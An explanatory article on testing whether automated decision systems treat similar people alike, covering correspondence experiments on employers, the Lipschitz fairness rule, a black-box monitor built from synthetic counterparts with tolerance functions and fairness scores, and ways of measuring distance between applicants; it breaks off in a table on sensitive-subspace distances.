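# Testing individual fairness with synthetic counterparts

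## Treating like cases alike, and how a computer can test for it

Testing individual fairness with synthetic counterparts checks whether a computer program that judges people treats similar people alike. Such a program, called a decision system, takes a description of a person and returns a score or a decision. Banks use decision systems to approve credit, employers to screen applicants, universities to rank candidates, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. To test one, an examiner alters a real person's description to create a similar but invented person, the synthetic counterpart, and gives both descriptions to the system. If the two outcomes differ more than the differences between the two people can justify, the examiner has found a possible case of unfairness. Economists ran similar tests on human employers decades ago, using invented job applications.

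### The principle, and two kinds of fairness

The principle that like cases deserve like treatment goes back to Aristotle, and hardly anyone rejects it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001), it is empty until someone states which features make two people equal for the purpose at hand. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white one, and gives the Black applicant's lower income as its reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses this pair to show how deeply philosophers disagree about which cases are alike. Some would call the two applicants unlike, while others hold that income is partly what race consists of in an unequal society, so the two may be alike. An examiner has to take a position on this before running any test.

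Computer scientists took up the principle in Dwork, Hardt and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They required that people who are similar with respect to a particular task receive similar outcomes, a requirement now known as individual fairness. It competes with group fairness, which asks that outcomes or error rates be comparable across groups such as men and women. A system can satisfy either one and fail the other. Take six applicants for two jobs, where the only relevant qualification is a test score:

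| Applicant | Test score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | reject |
| Beth | 70 | reject |
| Clara | 50 | hire |
| David | 90 | hire |
| Erik | 70 | reject |
| Frank | 50 | reject |

The employer hires women and men at the same rate, one in three. But Anna and David have the same score and opposite outcomes, and so do Clara and Frank. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a similar hiring example, in which the rate is 0.33 for both sexes but several individuals fare worse than people very like them. The pattern can also be deliberate. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who picks weak members of a minority to "justify" turning the whole group away later.

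Dwork and colleagues also illustrate the opposite failure, using a population of 1,000 in which 100 people belong to a minority. Ninety of those 100 have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900. A lender offers good terms to everybody with a high score and poor terms to everybody else. This satisfies individual fairness because people with similar scores get the same offer, but 90 per cent of the majority get good terms and only 10 per cent of the minority do. They add that a hostile lender could exploit this by replacing the poor offer with an insulting one, which would drive off nearly all its minority customers and few of the others.

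Individual fairness therefore cannot replace group fairness, and it does not guarantee decent treatment. *What's fair about individual fairness* gives the example of an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. The system treats similar people alike because it treats everyone alike, but applicants who would have succeeded at college still have a legitimate complaint. Unlike a hiring rate, which can only be computed for a group, individual fairness can be applied to a single person, such as Anna, by asking what would have happened to someone very like her.

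### Matched applications sent to human employers

Economists have long tested whether employers treat like applicants alike by running correspondence experiments, in which researchers answer job advertisements with invented applications that match in everything relevant and differ in one trait. Published examples from Britain date from 1970. The best-known American experiment is reported in Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). It addressed a problem with labour surveys, which leave out much of what employers see about an applicant, so two workers who look alike in the survey data may have looked quite different to the employer.

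They solved it by inventing the applicants. They took résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and swapped schools and past employers between the two cities so that the résumés were realistic but didn't belong to real people. From Massachusetts birth certificates they chose first names far more common among one race than the other, and they dropped the few that people in Chicago did not associate with the expected race. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one from each pair to carry a Black-sounding name.

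Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time (about one in ten) and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 per cent (about one in fifteen). Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as about eight extra years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate for white-sounding names from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent, but for Black-sounding names only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

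Because the researchers assigned the names at random, only the names can explain the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that a callback is not a job offer and that a distinctive name is not the same thing as race. More important for what follows, the experiment provides very weak evidence about any one employer. Employers called nobody in 83 per cent of cases, favoured the white-sounding names in 8.4 per cent and favoured the Black-sounding names in 3.5 per cent. That asymmetry is strong evidence about the labour market, but an employer who favoured one candidate may have had time for only one interview and picked between two good candidates on a whim.

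To tell whether a particular company discriminates, researchers need to apply to it many times. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, at up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received four pairs of applications, one of each pair with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white one. Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a standard of proof that allows for about one mistake among the 23.

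The result for sex illustrates the difference between group and individual fairness. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average across all the companies, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an auditor who looked only at the overall average would have found nothing wrong.

### The automated version in five steps

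A program makes a far more convenient subject than an employer. It does not grow suspicious when a hundred nearly identical applicants turn up in a minute, and if it contains no element of chance it gives the same answer to the same input every time. A single pair can then be conclusive about how the program treats those two inputs, where Kline and colleagues needed hundreds of applications per company. (Researchers have since sent altered résumés to language models too, whose answers can vary from one run to the next.)

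*Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, explains the automated test through a hypothetical university. Its decision system scores applicants to a computer science PhD programme on three facts: their last university's position in an official ranking, their grade average, and their standardised test result. An employee, Unica, rejects applicants who score below a threshold unless she finds something wrong with the scoring. She has 4,096 applications and cannot check each by hand, so she uses a monitor, a second program that checks the first. For an applicant named Alexa, the monitor works as follows.

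1. It takes the actual input, meaning the description of Alexa that the system was asked to score.
2. It makes synthetic counterparts, which are altered versions of that description. One has Alexa's grades and test result but comes from the university one place lower in the ranking.
3. It runs each counterpart through the same decision system and reads off the score.
4. It measures how far each counterpart differs from Alexa and how far their scores differ, and compares the gap in scores with the largest gap that a rule, fixed in advance, allows for two people that far apart.
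5. If some counterpart exceeds the limit, it flags Alexa's case and shows Unica the counterpart as evidence.

In the story, the counterpart from the lower-ranked university scores far higher than Alexa, high enough to avoid the rejection she faces. The monitor also flags two other applicants because the system scored them much higher than very similar people. Both kinds of flag matter because an undeserved advantage for one applicant may deprive another of a place.

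In practice, the second, third and fourth steps form a loop. The monitor uses earlier scores to choose the next counterpart, and it keeps searching for a larger gap until its time runs out.

In their correspondence experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan varied a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex that law or ethics forbids using in such decisions. The university's system receives neither race nor sex, and the monitor varies whatever the system does receive. It can therefore expose arbitrary treatment unrelated to any protected group, as well as a seemingly harmless feature that acts as a proxy for one.

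The other difference is that the monitor compares Alexa with people who may not exist. Some monitors use only real cases, which here would mean comparing her with the other 4,095 applicants. But Baum and colleagues point out that Unica has no reason to expect any of them to have exactly the right combination of university, grades and test result. Alexa has a grievance even if none of them does.

### Testing from outside, before release and in use

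Throughout the five steps, the monitor treats the decision system as a black box, which can be studied only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. For outsiders this is often the only option. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Software doping analysis for human oversight*, note that intellectual property rights usually keep the people who depend on commercial software from examining how it works, and that software built by machine learning is hard to understand even with full access. A black-box test works the same way on a simple formula and on a neural network. A regulator or watchdog organisation can run it without the manufacturer's source code, but must be able to submit a large number of invented people to the system, which the manufacturer may be reluctant to allow.

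The test shows the examiner that a gap exists but does little to explain why. It also covers only the unfairness that the system itself introduces. If a school graded Alexa too harshly, her grade average enters the system as a fact and her counterparts inherit it, so the monitor cannot detect the problem. The monitor also cannot show whether Unica misreads a score or decides badly once she has it.

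An examiner can run such a test before an organisation puts a system into service, or monitor each decision as the system makes it. Testing before release leaves time for a long search and a chance to repair the system before it harms anyone. But the examiner must guess which people the system will assess, and may put most of the effort into combinations of facts that no applicant will ever present. Baum and colleagues argue that the possibility of unfair treatment is at most a threat, and that what matters in practice is whether the system treats actual applicants unfairly. Monitoring can check this for the current applicant, but the check must finish before Unica has to decide. The search is therefore shorter, and may miss a counterpart revealing unfair treatment that a longer search would have found. The two approaches complement each other and can use the same search procedure.

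### From diesel engines to applicants

The monitor in Unica's story comes from a group centred on Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, whose members include computer scientists, philosophers, legal scholars and a psychologist. The monitor's original purpose came from research by Sebastian Biewer and others in the group on software doping, their term for hidden functions that a manufacturer adds to a program against the interest of its users or of society.

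The standard example is the diesel emissions scandal. European regulators approved each car model on a single laboratory test with a published speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle. Manufacturers could therefore write software that recognised the test and switched off emission cleaning outside it, and over more than ten years they put such software into millions of cars. The researchers' remedy was to drive the car along speed profiles slightly different from the official one and require that the exhaust values also differ only slightly.

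The fairness monitor applies the same reasoning to people. The real applicant corresponds to the official driving cycle, the synthetic counterparts to the slightly altered drives, and the score to the exhaust. Unlike doping, which is deliberate by definition, unfair scoring need not be intentional. The monitor would flag Alexa's case whether someone had rigged the system against her university or the system had picked up the pattern from old admissions data. Comparing applicants is also much harder than comparing drives. Engineers can compare two drives by their speeds at each moment, but no instrument measures how similar two applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues counted the need for such a measure among the most challenging aspects of their approach.

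## The fairness rule and the score of a gap in outcomes

A computer can apply the limit in Alexa's case only if someone writes it as a formula. Most published versions derive from one inequality, which Dwork and colleagues wrote for programs that decide partly by chance.

### The Lipschitz rule

In the setting of Dwork and colleagues, a program gives each person a set of probabilities instead of a single outcome, for example a 70 per cent chance of a loan and a 30 per cent chance of refusal. Write M(x) for the probabilities that person x receives. A number d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and a number D measures how different their probabilities are. The rule requires, for every pair of people x and y,

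D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

If two borrowers are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70 per cent chance of a loan, the second must have a chance between 60 and 80 per cent. This rule is called a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much one quantity may change for a given change in another.

The range from 60 to 80 assumes that D is the plain difference between the two chances. Dwork and colleagues also consider a ratio measure, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any outcome's probability differs between the two people. The choice matters most when chances are small. Chances of 1 and 5 per cent differ by four points, as do chances of 50 and 54 per cent, so the plain difference treats the two pairs alike. On the ratio measure, the first pair is 1.61 apart, because one person is five times as likely to succeed, while the second pair is only 0.08 apart.

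They meant the inequality as a constraint on building a program. Giving everybody the same probabilities always satisfies it, so they look among all the programs that satisfy it for the one that costs the organisation least. A monitor uses the same inequality to test a program that somebody else has already built. Such a program often involves no chance at all, and Biewer and colleagues restate the rule for that case. Write P(i) for the outcome that program P returns for input i, d_In for the input distance between two descriptions and d_Out for the outcome distance between two results. Then, for all inputs i₁ and i₂,

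d_Out(P(i₁), P(i₂)) ≤ L × d_In(i₁, i₂).

The constant L sets how much difference in outcome the rule allows for each unit of difference between people. Dwork and colleagues omit L because they build the scale into d.

The rule applies to pairs, while the monitor alters one person's description, but the two approaches are equivalent. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proves that a program obeys the Lipschitz rule if and only if, for every ρ, changing an input by a distance of at most ρ changes the outcome by at most L × ρ.

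### Why fixed pass marks break the rule

Dwork and colleagues worked with probabilities because a fixed cutoff breaks the fairness rule. Suppose a college admits everyone with a test score of 70 or more. Applicants with 69.99 and 70.01 are nearly identical but get opposite outcomes. Raising L doesn't help, because two applicants on opposite sides of the cutoff can always be even closer together. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove the general result that if the possible inputs form a continuous range, any fixed yes-or-no program that accepts some people and rejects others breaks the rule for some pair.

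A lottery avoids the problem. The college could let the chance of admission rise steadily from zero at a score of 65 to certainty at 75, so that each extra mark adds ten percentage points. But the same applicant might then get in on one draw and fail on the next, which Wu and colleagues also count as a kind of unfairness. They also study a compromise in which the organisation draws a single pass mark at random and applies it to everybody. Before the draw, each applicant has the same chance as in the lottery, and two applicants one mark apart have only a one in ten chance of getting different results, although someone will still narrowly miss whatever pass mark is drawn.

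The university's monitor avoids this by comparing scores before Unica applies her threshold. But a plain difference between scores lacks a guarantee that comes with either of the distances between probabilities that Dwork and colleagues use. With those distances, two people's results cannot end up further apart than the rule allows, whatever an organisation later does with the outcomes. Scores of 0.501 and 0.499 are almost equal, yet a threshold of 0.5 turns them into an acceptance and a rejection. Showing that Alexa's score is fair therefore does not show that the decision based on it is fair.

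### Three objections and a more flexible rule

Biewer and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz rule is ill suited to monitoring, first because it is too rigid. The permitted gap grows in proportion to the distance between two people, so an L that permits a small, steep rise in the score also permits an equally steep rise over a much greater distance.

They also object that the rule covers every input the program could accept, including descriptions that fit no plausible person. A program could fail because it treats two absurd applicants inconsistently, which harms nobody. This objection applies more to the rule as Biewer and colleagues restate it than to the original, because Dwork and colleagues remark that they take the individuals to be real people, not the potentially huge set of all possible descriptions.

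Finally, nobody can check all the pairs. A program that receives five marks, each a whole percentage from 0 to 100, accepts about 10.5 billion different inputs, which form more than 10¹⁹ pairs. Even comparing one applicant with every other possible applicant would take four months at a thousand comparisons a second.

Their replacement, which they call func-fairness, starts from the people the system has actually been asked to judge. For every actual input i and every possible input i′,

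d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′)).

The tolerance function f takes the distance between two people and returns the largest distance between their outcomes that the examiner will accept. It can have any shape, so the limit no longer has to grow in proportion to the distance between the people. If the examiner chooses f(d) = L × d and treats every possible input as an actual one, the rule becomes the Lipschitz rule. Biewer and colleagues call d_In, d_Out and f together a fairness contract. They advise against tailoring it to the particular people under review, because the monitor could then introduce unfairness itself.

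Robustness is how well a program's output withstands small changes to its input. Researchers distinguish local robustness requirements, which apply near one given input, from global ones, which apply near every input. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) classifies individual fairness as global. Func-fairness reduces it to a local requirement around each person who has applied.

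This fully answers the objection about rigidity but only partly answers the other two. The second input, i′, can still be anything the program accepts, including an implausible person. Biewer and colleagues tolerate this because they expect a competent overseer to recognise and dismiss an absurd comparison, whereas an overseer who never receives a warning can do nothing. To deal with the number of comparisons, their monitor searches for a bad one without trying them all.

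### A worked example from hiring

To show what the tolerance function adds, Biewer and colleagues invent a simple hiring system. Other programs first give each applicant five marks between 0 and 1, for education, experience, personality, mental ability and skills such as foreign languages. The system converts each mark into a subscore of at most 0.2 and adds the five subscores, so the total also lies between 0 and 1. Each of the first four subscores rises until its mark reaches 0.8, then slowly falls because the applicant becomes overqualified. Skills count for less, but the job requires a minimum of them, so the skill subscore jumps at a mark of about 0.19.

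The outcome distance is the difference between two applicants' total scores. The input distance is the square root of their average squared difference across the five marks. Applicants at opposite extremes on every mark are exactly 1 apart. When applicants differ on only one mark, the input distance is the difference on that mark divided by the square root of five, about 2.24.

An applicant called John has 0.5 on each of the first four marks, and each adds 0.12 to his score. His skill mark of 0.20 adds 0.05, for a total of 0.53. His synthetic counterpart, Synthia, has the same marks except for a skill mark of 0.19, just before the jump, which adds 0.02 and brings her total to 0.50. The distance between them is 0.01 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.0045 and their scores differ by 0.03, so the Lipschitz rule permits the gap only if L is at least about 6.7. Biewer and colleagues regard a small jump of this kind as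 normal and fair, so they set L to 6.7.

Biewer and colleagues then alter the system so that the skill subscore makes a much larger jump. John keeps his marks, but his skill subscore is now 0.19 and his total 0.67. His counterpart Synclair, identical except for a skill mark of 0.13, gets a skill subscore of 0.01 and a total of 0.49. A difference of seven percentage points on the least important mark lowers her total by 0.18, more than a quarter of John's score. They stipulate that this is unfair, but the Lipschitz rule with L = 6.7 does not detect it, because John and Synclair lie 0.0313 apart and the rule permits a gap of 0.21 at that distance.

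It misses it because small permitted gaps add up. If a loss of 0.03 is acceptable for each step of 0.01 down the skill scale, then seven such steps make a loss of 0.21 acceptable, and a limit that grows in proportion to distance has no way to object. The tolerance function in the example becomes stricter as the distance grows:

- f(d) = 0.001 + 8d for distances up to 0.01
- f(d) = 0.001 + 4d for distances above 0.01 and up to 0.1
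- f(d) = 0.001 + 2d for distances above 0.1

The first line applies to John and Synthia and allows a gap of about 0.037, so their gap of 0.03 passes. The second line applies to John and Synclair and allows a gap of about 0.126, so their gap of 0.18 fails.

The argument in this example works only if each "jump" in the score is a steep slope rather than a clean break. Suppose the small jump were a clean break just below John's skill mark. A counterpart with a mark of 0.199 would then score 0.50 while lying only 0.0004 from John. At that distance the Lipschitz rule permits a gap of 0.003 and the tolerance function one of 0.005, so the jump would violate both, although Biewer and colleagues want to permit it. And if the large jump took place entirely between 0.13 and 0.14, the scores of two applicants on either side of it would violate the Lipschitz rule after all. Clean breaks are common in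 practice. For example, the score from a decision tree, a standard type of machine-learned program, changes only in clean breaks. To tolerate a break of a certain height, an examiner has to choose a tolerance function that is at least that high at distance zero.

This f also drops just past a distance of 0.010, where the gap it permits falls from 0.081 to 0.041, and it doesn't return to 0.081 until a distance of 0.020. A pair of applicants with a gap of 0.06 would therefore pass at a distance of 0.010, while a pair with the same gap would fail at 0.011, although the second pair is less alike and so has more reason to score differently. Keeping the three slopes but starting each line where the previous one ends would remove the drop. That version would permit a gap of 0.166 between John and Synclair and still catch the fault, but by a much smaller margin. Biewer and colleagues offer their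 f only as an illustration and say that a realistic one would have to be more sophisticated.

### Choosing the shape of the tolerance function

Simpler functions than theirs can also distinguish the two cases. Wu and colleagues use the linear function α × d + β, where β is the gap allowed even between people who are almost identical. They also describe a threshold form, which they credit to Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. Within a certain distance, outcomes may differ by no more than a fixed amount, and beyond that distance there is no limit. The diesel test that the monitor is based on also has this form, with one constant for the drive and another for the exhaust. The numbers in the second and third rows of the table are invented for the comparison.

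| Tolerance function | Limit for John and Synthia (gap 0.03) | Limit for John and Synclair (gap 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Line from zero: 6.7d | 0.030 | 0.210 |
| Line from above zero: 0.03 + 3d | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| Threshold: 0.05 up to distance 0.05, then no limit | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Three-part function of Biewer and colleagues | 0.037 | 0.126 |

Only the line from zero fails to separate the acceptable gap from the unacceptable one. The example therefore counts against a limit that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the difference between two people, and adding a single constant to the limit is enough to meet that objection. However, the constant also lets the program give near-identical people outcomes up to 0.03 apart for no reason.

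As Wu and colleagues point out, neither the threshold form nor the Lipschitz rule contains the other. The threshold in the table lets two almost identical people score 0.05 apart, which no Lipschitz rule permits if they are close enough. A Lipschitz rule also limits the score gap between two people who are 0.06 apart, while the threshold sets no direct limit for them. The literature sometimes blurs these differences, as when the review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) presents the two as equivalent.

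All these functions are limited because they depend only on the distance between two people, not on their positions. The small jump in the hiring example seems fair because the job requires a minimum of skills. But a tolerance function that permits this jump also permits one of the same size in the middle of the personality scale, where nothing justifies it. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) describes a relaxation by Petersen and others that does vary with position. It requires only that each input has some neighbourhood within which a Lipschitz condition holds, so the constant can be large in one region and small in another. An examiner would then have to justify each region's constant separately.

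The function f adds nothing that the original rule could not express. Dwork and colleagues require only that their distance between people is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between a person and themselves. One could therefore use the hiring example's f(d_In) as the distance between any two different applicants and apply the 2011 inequality unchanged. Defining f separately is still useful because it keeps two questions apart. People who know the job can judge how alike two applicants are, while a regulator or an employer's lawyers may have to decide how large a gap in outcomes a given difference between them can justify.

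Researchers have given the second question much less attention. According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), most work improves the measure of distance but is vague about the radius within which two people count as similar, so the same program can look fair in one audit and unfair in another. Biewer and colleagues do not recommend a function either, because they consider the systems too diverse for a default.

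### The fairness score

The rule gives a yes or a no for each comparison. To search for bad comparisons, a monitor also needs to know how close each one comes to the limit. Biewer and colleagues define the fairness score of an actual input i and a synthetic counterpart s as the permitted gap minus the observed one:

F(i, s) = f(d_In(i, s)) − d_Out(P(i), P(s)).

If F is zero or more, the gap is within the limit. If F is negative, the gap exceeds the limit, and s is a counterexample to the rule. F is 0.0368 − 0.03 = 0.0068 for John and Synthia, and 0.1262 − 0.18 = −0.0538 for John and Synclair. A person's overall score is the lowest F over all the counterparts the monitor has tried, because one negative F is enough to break the rule.

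A raw score is hard to interpret alone. Exceeding the limit by 0.05 is serious where the limit is 0.04 and minor where it is 0.8. Biewer and colleagues therefore divide F by the limit that applied to the comparison, which gives a normalised score:

F ÷ f(d_In(i, s)) = 1 − d_Out(P(i), P(s)) ÷ f(d_In(i, s)).

A value of 1 means the two outcomes are identical, and 0 means the gap equals the limit. At −1 the gap is twice the limit, and at −2 it is three times the limit. John and Synthia get about +0.18, since their gap is 82 per cent of what f permits. John and Synclair get about −0.43, since their gap is 43 per cent over the limit. The division fails where f is zero, so each line of the example's tolerance function includes the extra 0.001.

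Their program performs these operations in a particular order. It first finds the counterpart with the lowest raw F and only then divides. Biewer and colleagues do not discuss what follows from this, but simple arithmetic shows that the counterpart with the lowest raw score need not have the lowest normalised one. Take an applicant with two invented counterparts and the tolerance function from the hiring example:

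| | Near counterpart | Far counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Input distance | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Permitted gap | 0.041 | 0.321 |
| Observed gap | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| F | −0.059 | −0.079 |
| Normalised score | −1.44 | −0.25 |

The program would return the far counterpart with a score of −0.25, which looks only modestly over the limit. It would not report the near counterpart, whose gap is almost two and a half times the limit. An overseer who sorts cases by normalised score would rank this applicant well below someone with a score of −0.5, although the evidence against the system is stronger in this applicant's case.

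For people whom the system treats fairly, the same order of operations causes a worse distortion. The search begins by comparing the applicant with an exact copy of themselves. The distance and the gap are both zero, so F equals f(0), or 0.001 in the hiring example. Since the program keeps the lowest value it finds, nobody's result can be higher than that. Synthia's F is 0.0068, so she can't replace John's copy as the returned counterpart. Unless another counterpart has an F below 0.001, the program returns the copy, divides 0.001 by 0.001, and gives John a perfect normalised score of 1, even though the comparison with Synthia puts him most of the way to the limit. With a Lipschitz limit, where f(0) is zero, the lowest F is exactly zero for every fairly treated person. Biewer and colleagues present the minimum as a measure of how far somebody is from being treated unfairly, but it can't serve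 as one with tolerance functions like these.

Both problems disappear if the program searches for the lowest normalised score from the start, provided that f is positive everywhere. This would change which counterparts the search pursues and which one the overseer sees. Each comparison would still get the same verdict, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign of F.

### Better and worse treatment

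In the hiring example, d_Out measures only the size of the difference between two scores, so F is the same whether a person scored too far above a counterpart or too far below. The sign of P(i) − P(s) shows the direction. If it is negative, the system treated the actual person worse than the counterpart, and if it is positive, better. John's difference from Synclair is +0.18, so the system favoured him. His score may be too high, Synclair's may be too low, or both may be somewhat off, and only someone who looks at the marks and knows the job can tell which.

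One person can also be the lower scorer in one violation of the rule and the higher scorer in another. Suppose that in the altered hiring system the skill subscore climbs evenly between the marks of 0.13 and 0.20, and that a real applicant, Mara, matches John on everything except her skill mark, which is 0.165, halfway between the two. Her total is 0.58. John scores 0.09 more than she does and Synclair 0.09 less. Each of them is at a distance of 0.0157 from her, where the tolerance function allows a gap of 0.064, so both comparisons break the rule, with the same F of −0.026. The same happens to anyone in the middle of a range where the score climbs too steeply.

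The published program returns only one counterpart. If it happened to return Synclair, an overseer would learn that the system had favoured Mara and might mark her down. If it happened to return John, the same overseer might mark her up. A simple extension, which is not part of the published method, would use two one-sided scores:

F_worse(i, s) = f(d_In(i, s)) − (P(s) − P(i))

F_better(i, s) = f(d_In(i, s)) − (P(i) − P(s))

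F_worse is negative only if the counterpart scored too far above the person, and F_better only if the counterpart scored too far below. For any one counterpart, the smaller of the two equals the original F, so whenever F is negative, at least one of the two scores is too. The monitor would search once for the lowest F_worse and once for the lowest F_better, and show the overseer a counterpart from each side. Two searches need twice as many runs of the decision system, unless each search is limited to half as many. A single search that records the lowest value on each side uses fewer runs, but once it finds a promising violation on one side, it will tend to stay there and explore the other side poorly.

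Calling outcomes better or worse also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. That is true of a score, which everyone wants to be higher, but not of many other outcomes. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, describe a careers fair where three equally qualified students each prefer a different employer. The Lipschitz rule requires all three to have similar chances of an interview with each employer, so it forbids an arrangement in which each student interviews only with their favourite. Kim and colleagues relax the rule so that a person's outcome may differ from a similar person's by more than the limit, as long as the first person likes it at least as much as some outcome within the limit.

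When everybody wants a high score, their condition reduces to F_worse, under which nobody may score too far below a similar person, but a person who scores too far above one has no complaint. Among real people, F_worse still catches every excessive gap, because each pair is compared from both sides and one applicant's excessive advantage appears as another's disadvantage. With synthetic counterparts, it can miss some. Synclair does not exist, so no one checks the comparison from her side, and a monitor that used only F_worse would not flag John's inflated score. A lender with money for every sound borrower may accept this, but an employer with one vacancy needs F_better as well.

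## Measuring how similar two people are

Because the tolerance function depends on the distance between two people, an examiner who measures distance differently can turn a violation into a pass while the decision system stays exactly as it was. A change of units is enough. Suppose a bank's system scores three loan applicants on their income and their years in their current job:

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Score |
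|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | $40,000 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Omar | $40,500 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Petra | $43,000 | 11 | 0.68 |

To combine the two differences, the examiner squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. With income in dollars, Nadia is 500.1 from Omar and 3,000.0 from Petra, because a difference of ten years in a job adds very little to a difference of $500. With income in thousands of dollars, she is 10.01 from Omar and 3.16 from Petra. The choice of unit can therefore change the result if the examiner flags anyone whose score differs by more than 0.1 from that of the nearest applicant. When income is in dollars, the nearest applicant is Omar, and the examiner flags Nadia because she scores 0.20 more than he does. When income is in thousands, the nearest is Petra, and the examiner doesn't flag Nadia because she scores 0.02 more than Petra.

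The usual remedy is to divide each difference by the range of that feature among the applicants, so that every difference falls between 0 and 1. This removes the units, but the result depends on who else applied. If incomes run from $20,000 to $120,000, the $3,000 difference between Nadia and Petra is 3 per cent of the range. Adding one applicant who earns $3 million reduces it to 0.1 per cent. Fixing the ranges in advance prevents this, but the chosen ranges still determine how much a difference in one feature counts relative to a difference in another. With a range of $100,000 for income and 40 years for time in a job, one year counts as much as $2,500, and only someone who knows lending can judge whether that weighting is right.

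### Ranks and categories

Some features have an order but no natural unit. The university in Unica's story uses the rank of an applicant's last university. Subtracting one rank from another assumes that the step from 1st to 11th place means as much as the step from 201st to 211th. Similarly, numbering a school certificate, a bachelor's degree, a master's degree and a doctorate from 1 to 4 assumes that the steps between them are equal.

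Categories such as occupation have no natural order. The simplest measure is 0 for the same occupation and 1 for different ones, which puts a nurse as far from a paramedic as from a pilot. If income is scaled from 0 to 1, any change of occupation also counts as much as moving from the lowest income to the highest. An examiner can instead write a table of distances between occupations, but would have to justify 190 distances for just 20 occupations.

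Some people are not comparable, such as applicants to two different degree programmes. Biewer and colleagues allow for this by letting the distance between two people be infinite. If the tolerance function sets no limit at infinite distance, the monitor never flags such a pair.

### Combining the differences

The calculation for Nadia used the Euclidean distance. The main alternative, written L∞, keeps only the largest single difference. If two people differ by Δ₁ on the first feature, Δ₂ on the second and so on up to Δₙ, then

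Euclidean distance = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²)

L∞ distance = the largest of |Δ₁|, |Δ₂|, …, |Δₙ|

Euclidean distance and L∞ distance can give different nearest neighbours. In the hiring example with five marks, suppose one rival differs from John by 0.10 on a single mark and another differs by 0.05 on all five. The first rival is nearer by Euclidean distance (0.10 against 0.11), but the second is nearer by L∞ distance (0.05 against 0.10). L∞ is easier to explain to an applicant ("nobody within this limit differs from you by more than 0.05 on any mark"), but it counts someone slightly weaker on every mark as no further away than someone weaker by the same amount on only one.

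Both give every feature the same weight. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, allows unequal weights:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y))

Here x − y is the list of differences between the two people, and K is a square table of weights. For two features with differences Δ₁ and Δ₂, the expression under the root is k₁₁Δ₁² + 2k₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ + k₂₂Δ₂². The numbers k₁₁ and k₂₂ weight the two features, and k₁₂ adjusts for differences that occur together. K must be chosen so that the total is never negative, but the total may be zero for people who are not identical.

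Statisticians traditionally compute K as the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, to avoid counting overlapping features twice. Suppose grades and test results, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant who is one standard deviation better than another on both is then 1.03 away, compared with 1.41 on the Euclidean measure, because the two results largely contain the same information. But an applicant who is one standard deviation better on grades and one worse on the test is 4.47 away, because that combination is rare. An admissions office might consider the two applicants equally good. Because the rarity of a difference is a poor guide to its relevance, fairness researchers have instead taken their weights from the protected attributes or from people's judgments.

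### Ignoring differences linked to a protected attribute

If race has a weight of zero, two people who differ only in race are at distance zero, so they must receive the same outcome. But a proxy for race can still allow different outcomes. If a lender favours postcodes where few Black people live, a difference in postcode makes two applicants count as less similar, which permits a gap between their scores.

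Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, therefore give zero weight to whole combinations of features. Using records that include the protected attribute, they fit a logistic regression that predicts it from a weighted sum of the other features. The weights, w, give the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. They call the space spanned by this direction and the protected attribute the sensitive subspace. To measure the distance between two people, they remove the part of the difference that lies in this subspace and take the length of what remains. For a single direction w, scaled to length 1, this is the Mahalanobis distance with K = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary Euclidean distance.

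Consider a bank that knows the average house price in each applicant's postcode and the applicant's repayment record, both in standard deviations. If only the postcode helps to predict race, then w = (1, 0) and the distance depends on repayment alone. The postcode no longer excuses anything. But suppose that minority applicants in the data also have weaker repayment records, and that the regression gives w = (0.8, 0.6):

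| Difference in postcode | Difference in repayment | Euclidean distance | Distance after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

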